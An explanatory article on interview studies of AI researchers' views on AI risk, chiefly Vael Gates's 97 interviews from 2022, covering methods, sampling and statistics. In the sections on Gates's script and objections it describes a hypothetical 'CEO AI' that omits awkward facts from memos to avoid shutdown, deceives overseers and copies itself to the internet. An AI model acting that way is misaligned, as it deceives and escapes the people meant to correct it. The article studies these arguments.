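# Interviews of AI researchers about AI risk, as evidence and as outreach

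## What are these interviews, and how did the early ones work?

Since 2011, people who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence have been interviewing the researchers who build it. They mostly worry that AI systems more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and that humanity might lose control of its future or die out. Research that tries to prevent this is called AI safety. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do whatever people can do. Interviewers have defined AGI differently, so their numbers are harder to compare than they look.

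The interviewers have had two aims. The first is to gather evidence. AI researchers know the technology, so their opinion of the risk, or their indifference to it, is some evidence of how seriously outsiders should take it. The second is recruitment, which people in AI safety call field-building, meaning work to increase the number and skill of people working on the problem. Alexander Kruel, who began the earliest series, had both aims. He told researchers by email that the purpose was to estimate academic awareness of the risks. When a critic doubted that these researchers mattered much, Kruel replied that they would at least have heard of the risks now, and that one of them might get involved. Vael Gates, whose 97 interviews in early 2022 form the largest such project, argued for the risk during the conversations. The two aims conflict, because an interviewer who argues for the risk makes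 it harder to learn what the researcher already thinks.

### What a conversation adds to a questionnaire

In a fixed questionnaire, everyone is asked the same questions in the same words and the same order. A semi-structured interview is a conversation that follows a prepared list of questions, but the interviewer can reorder, skip or add questions. According to *How to use and assess qualitative research methods*, interviewers usually revise the list early on, as they learn more about the field. They also tend to avoid doing such interviews in writing, because it hinders the back-and-forth.

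Conrad and Schober, in *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, describe the trade-off. Even with standard wording, people may understand a question differently, but interviewers who are free to explain their terms may not all behave the same way. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, cite evidence that explaining the terms gets more accurate answers. It is unclear how far this applies to AI risk. In three of the four experiments that Conrad and Schober discuss, respondents answered from fictional scenarios, so the experimenters could check the answers, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction that way. Still, two people who both write "5%" may have had different questions in mind, and it usually takes a follow-up to find out.

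Surveys can miss the views of researchers who reject their assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take a large survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined. Some of them required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to outperform people at every task, and Dietterich pointed out that not every AI researcher takes this as given. His objection is missing from the survey's data, but it might have been the most useful part of an interview.

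Interviews also bring out people's reasons, including ones nobody has written down, and can show a person changing position halfway through an argument. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) set out to record unwritten views through 17 semi-structured interviews with safety experts, whose ideas often exist only in their heads and in lunchtime talk at the labs. Interviews with 17 people can show what the positions are, but not how common each one is. Adding up the answers also means little if each person answered slightly different questions.

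### Kruel's emailed questions

Kruel emailed academics a list of questions and published the answers of those who gave permission, so his interviews would usually be called open-ended questionnaires. The series ran from 2011 to 2013, by the dates in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (XiXiDu was Kruel's username on LessWrong, the community blog that carried the replies). *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, puts the number of experts at 37. One researcher declined to take part, saying it was too hard to qualify comments in an email.

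Kruel asked respondents by what year they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)" in programming, engineering, mathematics and science. They were to assume favourable politics and economics and no global catastrophe. Kruel also asked how probable it was that humanity would die out "as a result of badly done AI". A note defined "badly done" as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody can prove to be harmless.

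Twenty of the 37 gave all three dates. The medians were 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%, but individual answers varied widely. Richard Loosemore, who worked on AGI, gave 2015, 2020 and 2025, while Kevin Korb, who taught machine learning at Monash University, gave 2050, 2200 and 2500. The medians also leave out anyone who found the question unanswerable. Pat Hayes, a veteran of the field, rejected the idea of "human-level" intelligence because machines already exceed people in some ways and fall short in others. The people who did give dates were not a representative sample. AI Impacts classed 10 of the 27 respondents with reasonably detailed forecasts as AGI researchers, who had chosen to work on the technology whose arrival they were forecasting.

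AI Impacts concludes that most respondents found human extinction from AI implausible, and the replies it reprints, which it describes as an arbitrary selection, fit that conclusion. Brandon Rohrer wrote less than 1%, Peter Gacs near 1%, and Tim Finin .001. Hayes wrote "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." J. Storrs Hall could imagine it only if some military built a doomsday device and another called its bluff. But some respondents took the possibility much more seriously. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought people would survive only if the machines decided to keep some around. Donald Loveland said 95% in the long run, because he thought it was the natural course of evolution for artificial minds to replace humans. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, offered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" for extinction within about a year of human-level AI, and ranked AI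 as the biggest risk of the century.

The respondents didn't all answer the same question. Kruel asked how likely extinction would be if someone built a dangerous kind of AGI. Some respondents seem to have given low numbers because they doubted AGI would ever exist, which is irrelevant to that conditional probability. John Tromp's reply was about timing. He said that in his lifetime machines would not match humanity's own capacity to hasten its end. The wording of the question also changed. After Korb complained that it had no time frame, Kruel added "within 100 years" and noted that Korb had answered the earlier version. Some LessWrong readers worried that the letters would put researchers off the subject.

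When researchers answered by email, a date given partly as a joke could look the same on a spreadsheet as a serious one. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, Littman, who works on reinforcement learning (training by reward), gave 2050, 2062 and 2112 as his three dates, and remarked that he also expected P=NP in 2050. P=NP is the conjecture, which most computer scientists disbelieve, that a huge class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions. A reader wondered why anyone would put 40 percentage points of probability between 2050 and 2062. Littman explained that he had been "mostly being cheeky". Algorithms for one of those hard problems had been getting faster at a steady rate, and extending that trend would make the problem easy in 2050, but he put little stock in predicting the future that way. He had run a similar survey himself in 2001, and thought it revealed more about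 researchers' state of mind than about the future. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), the interviewer talked to him directly to learn why he saw little value in work on long-term risk. There he said more plainly that machines as smart as people will probably arrive, but very far in the future.

### Five optimists, 2019

AI Impacts held its own interviews live. *Interviews on plausibility of AI safety by default* describes the project as an exploration of arguments for expecting advanced AI to turn out safe without special effort. Asya Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviewing, and they picked people they knew to be relatively optimistic: the computer scientist Ernest Davis, the economist Robin Hanson, and the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave. Long (2019) explains in *Ernie Davis on the landscape of AI risks* that they approached Davis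 for his expertise and his critical review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

The early interviews were loosely structured. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Bergal began by admitting that they hadn't really planned how to talk to people. Later Long apologised for suggesting examples that Shah should have supplied, and Bergal for putting words in Shah's mouth. The central proposition also changed between interviews. Long described it to Shah as something like "it's extremely high value" for people to work on making AGI safer, but asked Davis only whether such work was valuable. Plenty of people would accept the weaker version but not the stronger one.

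But the loose format also let AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019) record detail that a checkbox answer would have almost entirely left out. Long asked how likely it was that advanced AI would pose a significant risk of harm without significant extra effort. Davis doubted that the question was well defined, much as Dietterich objected to the premises of his survey. Long then asked him to suppose that we got rid of all the AI safety institutes and let the powers that be do as they liked. Davis thought it fairly likely that people would use AI destructively and cause serious harm, but he put the chance of autonomous AI becoming one of our major problems in the next two hundred years at less than one in a hundred. He argued that intelligence isn't the same as power, since a genius from 2019 dropped into a Neolithic village could still be killed by the villagers, and that it is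 not all that difficult to build a machine that can't block its own off switch.

Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, wrote that all five seemed to expect AI to improve gradually, without a sudden jump. If that is right, systems will fail in small ways before they can fail in catastrophic ones. Shah's main reason for optimism was that researchers would fix those small problems as they appeared. Bergal saw this as a major source of disagreement with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for its pessimism. Her impression was that MIRI researchers expect fast progress and expect developers to patch over a fault and redeploy. Gleave, though one of the optimists, gave some support to the worry about patching, because he thought AI research had become almost obsessed with flashy results at the expense of reliable engineering.

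Bergal also noticed that few of the arguments were technical. Whether companies will stop to repair a broken system is a question about institutions, and she thought economists or sociologists might answer it better than safety researchers. This weakens the case for deferring to the optimists as much as to the pessimists. The last theme she noted was that interviewees wanted more debate, which they brought up without prompting. Shah and Gleave said they understood other people's views less well than they would like. Hanson complained that the people most worried about AI had stopped engaging with their long-standing critics once they had funding.

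The five interviewees were picked for their optimism, so the interviews can show that a coherent optimistic case exists and what it rests on, but not how many researchers hold it. Their agreement also doesn't amount to five independent findings, because anyone who looks for optimists will tend to find people who expect gradual progress. Bergal's notes cite four of the five on gradual progress, but not Davis, who was sceptical for other reasons.

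Readers also objected to the labels. One thought "safety by default" would mislead people who hadn't read the transcripts, since some of these optimists put the danger at around 10%. The reader recalled that when Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility", meaning 10%, Isidor Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. The optimists' 10% figures also measure different things. In Rohin Shah's summary of four of the conversations, Christiano's 10% is how much AI risk reduces the expected value of the future, while Gleave's is the chance that the safety problem is as hard as a caricature of MIRI's view would have it.

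Shah estimated a 90% chance that things would go well without extra intervention, a figure Bergal had introduced as "unusually large". A reader asked whom Bergal was comparing Shah with, since few safety researchers had published estimates, and worried that the remark could lead others to raise theirs just to match what they took to be the norm. Bergal answered that it was a personal impression from conversations, largely with people in the Bay Area who were concerned about AI risk. Shah added that on another day he might have said 80% or 95%. He had been speaking to three people and did not expect to be published. The 90% also covered only the risk of AI systems causing human extinction by pursuing goals opposed to ours, not every way AI could be unsafe. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Shah still thought catastrophic misalignment (AI with the wrong goals causing disaster) would probably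 not happen by default.

### The worried researchers of 2023

Four years later AI Impacts went to the other side. For AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, the organisers contacted researchers they knew, or knew of, at labs, safety organisations and universities. They had four core questions:

1. Who are you and what do you work on?
2. How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?
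3. What evidence for existential risk from AI do you find most convincing?
4. How would you sum up the state of the evidence?

Most of the interview time went to the third, with follow-up questions on misalignment and on power-seeking, meaning attempts by an AI system to gain resources or avoid shutdown. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) drew on the results, along with a literature survey and a database of examples.

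Everyone the organisers interviewed was already concerned about AI risk and spent at least part of their working time on reducing it. The organisers acknowledged that such people know the evidence well but have an incentive to overestimate its strength, so the interviews make a case for the risk claims rather than review them impartially. They also expected bias from their choice of whom to approach and from who agreed to take part.

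The concessions in these interviews are more interesting than the headline numbers. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, a theorist at the Alignment Research Center, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1–10%. He found the case that AI will become very powerful strong, partly because more computing power has reliably brought better performance. He was much less sure about misalignment. He thought it very common for models to learn a goal that fits their training but differs from the intended one in other situations, and he saw this happening at increasingly abstract levels. But the failures so far were easy to explain, and he could imagine reducing them with more training data. He saw no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of October 2023, and attributed only about half of the existential risk to misalignment. These doubts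 carry more weight from someone whose job is to work on the problem than they would from a sceptic.

Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind was similarly guarded about power-seeking. It was her central worry, but in AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she judged the evidence for it quite uncertain. She put the chance of extinction at around 10%, but over the next 15 years, so her figure isn't directly comparable with Hilton's. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor on a major lab's alignment team gave a 25% chance of extinction by 2100. The professor then went beyond the question and gave an 85% chance that people would permanently lose power over their own future, whether or not they survived.

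## What did Vael Gates ask 97 AI researchers, and what did they answer?

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom between 2 February and 4 March 2022. Unlike AI Impacts, which had looked for people with known views, Gates mostly wanted ordinary machine learning researchers. Many of them had never thought much about the distant future of AI.

*Interviews*, an archived page from Arkose, the nonprofit Gates founded, describes 92 of the interviewees as randomly selected from researchers who submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The other five came from recommendations. They were generally more senior, and Gates expected their opinions about safety to be particularly useful.

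Gates recruited researchers by cold email and later posted the core of the message on LessWrong. The email described a study of how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field, offered payment, and didn't mention AI safety. One sample question was about the largest benefits and risks of AI, so recipients could guess that risk would come up, but not which risks Gates had in mind. In a talk at Stanford that June, Gates (2022) explained that the email deliberately left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of recipients replied.

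Eighty-six of the interviews formed an academic study under a university ethics board. Gates ran the other 11, including those with the five recommended experts, as a separate project that paid participants more. Gates doubted that the experts would have talked without the money.

The people who accepted were mostly young, male and academic. Eighty-seven of the 97 (90%) were male. The median age was about 30, estimated from the year they finished their first degree. Thirty-eight were PhD students and only three were full professors. Sixty-six people (68%) worked only in academia, 21 only in industry, and the rest in both or at research institutes. Fifty-seven worked in the USA, though only 27 had taken their first degree there.

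The interviews took place just before a run of striking new models in April and May 2022, such as the image generator DALL-E 2, and months before ChatGPT. Russia invaded Ukraine partway through, and researchers brought it up. Gates thought the invasion might have made the world feel less stable to them and existential risk more pressing.

### The script

Gates first asked interviewees about their own research, then what excited and worried them most about AI, and what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Most hopes were about automation, productivity and convenience. Health and self-driving cars also came up often. The worries were much more varied, and included biased algorithms, surveillance, military uses, academics being pushed out of the field, and another "AI winter", a long stall in progress. Most people hadn't thought 50 years ahead, and many said the question was very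 difficult.

Gates then gave a self-described spiel, asking interviewees to imagine AI with the cognitive abilities to replace all current human jobs, such as a CEO AI or a scientist AI. Gates pointed out that the deep learning boom had begun only in 2012, and that ten years later GPT-3, a large language model, could already write text, translate, and do some coding and mathematics. If money, talent, algorithms and hardware kept improving, Gates said, this approach might grow into something much more general, or it might hit a limit and need replacing. Gates asked whether, either way, such systems would ever exist, and if so, when. Interviewees therefore heard a short argument for taking AGI seriously before they gave a date.

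Gates used the CEO AI again to introduce the alignment argument. In this example, someone tells the AI to maximise profit, but also to try not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Gates said that researchers don't know how to turn human values and intentions into mathematical goals that a machine can pursue, and may not know in the future either. Gates then asked what interviewees thought of the claim that very intelligent systems won't pursue exactly the goals their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

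In the instrumental incentives argument, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans are failing because people keep shutting it down. If it needs human approval, and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave out the awkward information. Gates stressed that nobody has given this AI a survival instinct, and that it avoids being shut down only because it can't achieve its goal if it is off. Gates then asked interviewees whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and whether that would be dangerous.

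After presenting the arguments, Gates sometimes asked whether the interviewee would work on alignment, meaning research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. If there was time, Gates also asked about policy, colleagues and the public. Gates pushed back on many of the answers, so some conversations never reached the second argument.

### One conversation

For *Interview with David Duvenaud*, held on the first day of the project, Gates (2022) used an earlier version of the script that did not include the CEO AI or the later wording of the two arguments. Duvenaud, a deep learning professor at the University of Toronto, hardly needed them because he already knew the AI safety world and called himself a hanger-on of it.

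Duvenaud's hopes included curing disease and one day being part of a "planet sized computer brain". He worried about machines that make themselves more powerful, and about ordinary governments, which he thought could become permanent dystopias like North Korea with or without AI. He expected that in 50 years at least some AGI would be more reliable and useful than the average worker, and that most people would be economically marginal. Gates said this wasn't a very exciting future and asked him to rate it out of ten. Duvenaud said it was pretty optimistic, because so many people today are stuck in terrible jobs.

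The follow-up questions changed the record in at least two places. When asked for a date, Duvenaud described expensive AI experts within five or ten years and very rapid change five or ten years after that. Gates summarized this as costly AGI in 10 years and cheaper AGI in 20. Duvenaud then explained that he had been describing the most likely outcome in a distribution with a long tail of later dates, and that the real answer was probably 10 or 20 years longer. Later he said he had spent perhaps 1,000 hours on AGI research, an answer that a form would have left uncorrected. When Gates asked whether that meant building AGI or making it safe, Duvenaud said he had meant safety and cut the figure to 400 or 500 hours.

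Duvenaud also said that little had come of those hours. He had abandoned safety papers halfway through because their points seemed too obvious, and had then seen other people publish much the same thing and make a useful contribution. He thought current safety research was "doomed" to fall short of fully aligned systems, but couldn't think of anything better for the field to do. He didn't want the field to grow much faster, because he feared it would fill up with people who cared more about status than about the problem.

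Gates mostly listened, and didn't mention being part of the AI safety community until the last minutes of the interview. Even so, Duvenaud was watching Gates's reactions, and at one point said those reactions made him feel like an outlier.

### Will AGI happen?

Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang, with some help from Gates, tagged passages in the transcripts, and Maheen Shermohammed used the tags to count similar answers. Interviewees often changed their positions during a conversation, so most of the results show how many people said something at some point, not their final positions.

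Seventy-three of the 97 said at some point that AGI would happen. Thirty said at some point that it wouldn't, and nine of those said both. Among the 72 people who gave any time frame, the answers were:

| When AGI will come | People |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 |
| In more than 200 years | 13 |
| A very wide range | 20 |

The rows add up to more than 72 because some people gave more than one answer. Most of Gates's interviewees thought AGI was possible, but relatively few expected it soon. A decade before, Kruel's respondents had typically given earlier dates, but they included many AGI researchers.

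The people who said "never" most often said they couldn't see current progress leading to AGI. Others thought AGI would require a paradigm beyond deep learning, a full understanding of the brain, or a robot body that grows up somewhat as a person does. Some thought there was something special about human biology or creativity, or found it strange that people could build something smarter than themselves. Gates replied to this last group that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that engineers are in many ways more efficient than evolution. This is a decent answer to the claim that AGI is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when AGI might arrive, because evolution took a very long time.

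A few interviewees thought people would see the danger and stop. Gates doubted that humans are good at stopping something backed by huge amounts of money and power. Some interviewees wanted to talk about consciousness, but Gates tried to steer them away from it because an AI could be dangerous without being conscious.

### Two arguments, 55 acceptances each

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 said at some point that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both. The argument claims that AI systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous. In several of the common objections, researchers accepted the first claim but denied the second.

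One objection was that perfect alignment isn't needed. Another was that humans have alignment problems too, and society copes. Gates replied to the second that most people have much less power than an advanced AI would have, and that humans share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be far more alien. Gates also replied that people design AI systems, so they have a chance to align them in advance. The first two replies are reasons to expect more danger from AI than from people, but the third could just as well be a reason for optimism.

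The other common objections were about what developers will do. Some researchers expected developers to test systems before releasing them, or to write better objectives. The objection that puzzled Gates most was that alignment would be solved in the normal course of AI development, though that tag covered a very mixed set of answers. Gates acknowledged that researchers might keep getting better at alignment, but doubted it because of who was building the systems and what their goals were. Rohin Shah and the pessimists at MIRI have a similar disagreement.

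In one of the anonymous transcripts, an interviewee argued that GPT-3 had learned to imitate many people, so even if one of its "personalities" wanted to do harm, the others might interfere with its plans. Gates suggested training a model on one person's writing, but the interviewee answered that this would take an enormous amount of text. On LessWrong, one reader agreed that no single person writes enough, but thought a short prompt was enough to keep the model in one character. Another pointed out that developers would presumably train a CEO AI to be coherent, because incoherence also makes a system less capable.

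The instrumental incentives argument did about as well. Of the 91 people who responded to it, 55 accepted it at some point and 51 rejected it at some point. In June, before the analysis was finished, Gates had told the Stanford audience that researchers agreed with this argument much less than with the first, but the final counts don't show that. Gates may have remembered how reluctantly people agreed, which the counts don't measure because they include everyone who ever said "valid".

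The most common objection was that developers wouldn't design the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) that way. On its own, this doesn't answer the memo story, in which nobody designs in a wish to survive. The objection would be stronger if developers could remove the incentive to survive. Gates told the audience about research that might make this possible, on systems that stay uncertain about their goals and so have a reason to ask people what they want. But the objection then depends on predicting that developers will succeed, which is hard to do without alignment research.

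The second most common objection was that humans or other AI systems would oversee the AI. Gates strongly supported oversight but thought a system that reasons better than its overseers might deceive them. When people said we could physically stop the machine, Gates replied that it might anticipate this and copy itself to the internet. Others proposed not telling the AI that it can be shut down, but Gates expected it to find out anyway as it dealt with the real world.

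All of these replies assume a very capable system. Gates acknowledged in June 2022 that none of this happened in the systems of the day, because they weren't good enough at reasoning. Gates also had some sympathy for researchers who said it was too early to predict how future systems would fail. Someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s wouldn't have known about deep learning and could hardly have made much progress. Gates's disagreement with these researchers was about timing. Gates thought it would make sense to wait if AGI were 300 years away, but it might be only 10, 20 or 40 years away.

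Some researchers accepted much of this but had other priorities. Seventeen said that people misusing AI was a bigger problem than AI with the wrong goals, and 11 said that other large-scale risks to humanity were more dangerous. Seven said they would need to know what type of AGI was coming before they could work on making it safe.

### Would they work on it?

About 76% of the interviewees knew the term "AI safety" and 41% knew "AI alignment", though Gates noted that people who recognised "alignment" couldn't necessarily define it. Thirty of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment, which may be why so few of them had considered joining the field.

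Gates asked 55 people whether they would work on alignment, and tended not to ask those who had rejected the arguments. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three already worked on the safety of advanced AI. Some others said yes but meant nearer-term safety work.

Almost all of the 13 had conditions. They wanted to learn more about the problem first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive to take one up. The people who said no often felt it wasn't their problem, because they had other interests, skills or positions. Some would have needed to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and others felt too far from the forefront of research to be a good fit. Few of these reasons are objections to the argument that misaligned AI is dangerous.

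When Gates asked the researchers what they would change about their colleagues' views, 41 had an answer. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, thirteen thought AI was overhyped, and ten wouldn't change anything.

### Transcripts, report and walkthrough

Gates published the 11 transcripts from the separate project first, because those interviewees had already agreed to it. The transcripts were anonymous, but Duvenaud and Michael Littman later let Gates name them. Littman had also answered Kruel's emails. Gates had not planned to release the other 86 transcripts, but wrote to those interviewees for permission in July 2022. Of these, 72 agreed, bringing the total to 83 transcripts.

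These appeared in early 2023 on the "AI Risk Discussions" website, along with Shermohammed's quantitative report and an interactive walkthrough by Lukas Trötzmüller. The material is now on Arkose's archived website. It includes a document that pairs tags with sample quotations, so readers can check what kind of statement received a tag such as "perfect alignment is not needed".

The walkthrough was meant to recreate the interview for people who hadn't had one. *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023) describes it as a set of short linked articles for AI researchers, based mostly on Gates's conversations. Its five chapters cover when AGI might come, alignment, instrumental incentives, how AI might be dangerous, and whether to work on safety. Trötzmüller had also interviewed 22 people from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and chose people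 who were sceptical about AI risk or about the importance of safety work.

The alignment chapter starts with the argument and asks whether the reader agrees. A reader who disagrees gets a list of objections. Choosing one, such as the objection about testing systems before deployment, opens a separate article with possible counterarguments. Gates's own answer to that objection, in the June talk, was that trial and error works only while people can still switch a system off and fix it. A capable system with slightly wrong goals would have a reason to prevent that, so its designers might get only one try. The reader then marks whether the article's counterargument is plausible and returns to the start of the chapter to try another objection or move on. The last page compares the reader's answers with the average visitor's.

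Trötzmüller and Gates weren't sure the guide was a good idea. In *AI Safety Arguments* they wrote that it couldn't replace a real conversation, because readers can choose from only a few options and then get a lot of text trying to counter their arguments. They worried that this might make some readers more resistant and do more harm than good. Trötzmüller also thought some arguments needed to be more rigorous. The guide had no way to ask a reader whether "AGI research" meant building AGI or making it safe, a distinction that came up in Duvenaud's interview.

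## How well do the answers show what AI researchers believe?

Gates's cold emails usually got replies from fewer than 5% of the conference authors, so recruiting the 92 randomly selected interviewees probably took more than 1,800 emails. If people who reply hold different opinions from people who don't, the sample misrepresents the whole group. Survey researchers call this non-response bias, and a bigger sample doesn't fix it.

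### Who replied

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 (58%) accepted it at some point. For a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. That margin accounts only for chance in who is selected, and it assumes that everyone selected takes part.

Suppose 5% of the people Gates emailed took part, and 58% of them accepted the argument. Those who accepted it would be about 3% of everyone invited. The share of all invitees who would accept it could then be anywhere from 3%, if everyone else would have rejected it, to 98%, if everyone else would have accepted it. The interviews alone can't narrow that range.

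Neither extreme is plausible, but milder assumptions can be tested too. If people inclined to accept the argument were one and a half times as likely to reply as others, the true share would be 48%. If they were twice as likely, it would be 41%, and if they were half as likely, 73%. Response rates do differ this much between groups. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' large surveys of AI researchers, reports in the surveys' *FAQ* that women took part in the 2023 survey at about two-thirds of the overall rate.

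The direction of the bias is harder to guess. Gates's email didn't mention AI safety, so people could hardly accept or refuse because of their views on it. This precaution probably mattered. People who chose to attend a public event at Harvard gave a median estimate of around 50% for the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad, while AI researchers answering a very similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, but also to the different populations, some changes in wording and the two years between the surveys.

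Gates thought the people who replied were mostly friendly and sociable, had time to spare, and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn some money. These traits are not opinions about AI, but friendly people may be more willing to agree with a stranger who is making a case, which would raise the acceptance figures. The interviews took 40 to 60 minutes, which must also have put people off. In 2022 AI Impacts sent a questionnaire to about 4,271 authors from the same two conferences and got 738 responses, or 17%.

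### What counted as agreement

Interviewees knew which answer Gates was arguing for. People tend to give the answer an interviewer seems to want, which psychologists call a demand effect, and the interviews provide no way to distinguish this from real persuasion. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen also gave a date for it. Gates, in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, checked four of those nine and found that all four had said it wouldn't happen before they gave a date. The discussion may have convinced them, or they may have been polite to an interviewer who was paying them.

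Each question also joined two claims. Someone who expects imperfect alignment but denies that it is dangerous has to call the whole alignment argument invalid, and so does someone who expects no misalignment at all. The "invalid" count therefore combines two very different views.

Counting everyone who ever said "valid" made agreement look firmer than it was. Readers can get a stricter count from the published totals by subtracting the number of people who ever said "invalid" from the number who responded.

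| Argument | Responded | Ever said "valid" | Ever said "invalid" | Only ever said "valid" (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) | 37 (39%) |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) | 40 (44%) |

Most interviewees accepted the alignment argument at some point, but most also rejected it at some point, and at most 39% accepted it without wavering. Some people also gave more than one answer about when AGI would arrive. Twenty-three mentioned a date within 50 years, but only 16 gave that as their sole answer. For comparisons that needed one answer per person, the analysis used the earliest date each person mentioned, unless they had also given a very wide range. This put 19 people in the within-50-years group.

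Of the people who gave an answer about working on alignment, 12 of the 37 who had accepted the alignment argument (32%) and 4 of the 13 who never accepted it (31%) were interested in alignment research or already doing it. As shares of everyone in each group, the figures differ about twofold, at 12 of 55 and 4 of 40, because Gates tended not to ask sceptical or frustrated people whether they would work on alignment. The sample is far too small to show that accepting the argument makes no difference, but it gives no sign that it does.

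Unprompted answers are also hard to count. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Euan McLean points out that when some number of people held a view, the rest didn't necessarily disagree, because the topic didn't come up in every interview. The 17 of Gates's interviewees who were more worried about misuse are therefore a minimum, since nobody knows what the other 80 would have said if asked.

Finally, one person did most of the tagging. Gates helped and made occasional corrections, but didn't check all the tags systematically. The tagging wasn't blind, so a tagger's expectations of an interviewee could affect how they read an ambiguous passage. Even the researchers' fields were hard to label. Among people who described their work in the interview as deep learning, 55% never accepted the alignment argument. When the project classified people by their websites and Google Scholar profiles instead, the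 figure was 35%, so whether deep learning researchers look sceptical or sympathetic depends on the method. Opinions are probably harder to label than fields. Most of the transcripts are public, though, so anyone who doubts the tags can redo them.

### Do the best researchers agree more?

Gates reported that "top researchers", meaning those at better-ranked universities or with a higher h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written), were more likely to accept both arguments. Among the 67 people with the necessary data, accepting both had a correlation of −0.37 with university rank, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. The correlation is negative because better universities have lower rank numbers. If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time.

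Any single correlation from these interviews is weak evidence, because Maheen Shermohammed's analysis tested so many. It compared about 30 traits, such as field, country and seniority, with 12 measures of what people knew, thought or did, which makes about 360 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 18 apparently significant results, and the analysis found 26. With a second way of labelling researchers' fields, it found 17, slightly fewer than expected by chance.

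A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here requires a probability below about 0.014%. The probability for the university result is 13 times that limit. Only two results pass, and in both, researchers in "inference" were more likely to have heard of AI alignment.

The correction is strict, especially when many of the measures overlap, so the university result may still be real. University rank also correlates with accepting each argument separately, but those are the two halves of the same measure, so they aren't independent confirmation. Gates said that the figures had no correction for multiple comparisons and called the data on fields too chaotic to trust. Gates still used them to plan outreach, hoping to contact more people in inference and reinforcement learning and fewer in computer vision. That seems reasonable, since weak evidence is better than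 none when deciding whom to email next. But the evidence is much too weak to support the claim that the most capable researchers take AI risk more seriously.

Gates also observed that believing AGI will happen seemed to be almost a prerequisite for worrying about it, and this pattern has better support. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern from a far larger survey. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

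### What the large surveys add

O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 randomly chosen people who had recently published AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Only 5.3% finished it, and the analysed responses come from 4.3% of the people invited, which is no better than Gates's response rate. The sample is 44 times as large as Gates's, so its random error is only about 1.5 percentage points, but it is just as vulnerable to non-response bias.

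The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers, the figure given in the abstract, were about existential risk. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by careless misuse, misinformation and jobs. O'Donovan and colleagues take this as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term risk. But the 3% depends partly on how they categorized the answers. Alignment and control had a separate category with 4%, and advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment also had their own categories. Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, which is still a small minority.

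AI Impacts' surveys seem to give very different results. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reports that between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the wording. The two surveys can both be right, because someone can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. Gates's 58% also fits both, because a person can find an argument valid and still think developers will probably solve the problem.

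O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking for such probabilities at all. They think this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are rough guesses, but says they are enough to refute what people used to assume, that nobody in the field was worried. This is a good defence of the surveys, but it only supports the conclusion that many researchers take the risk seriously, which Gates's interviews also show.

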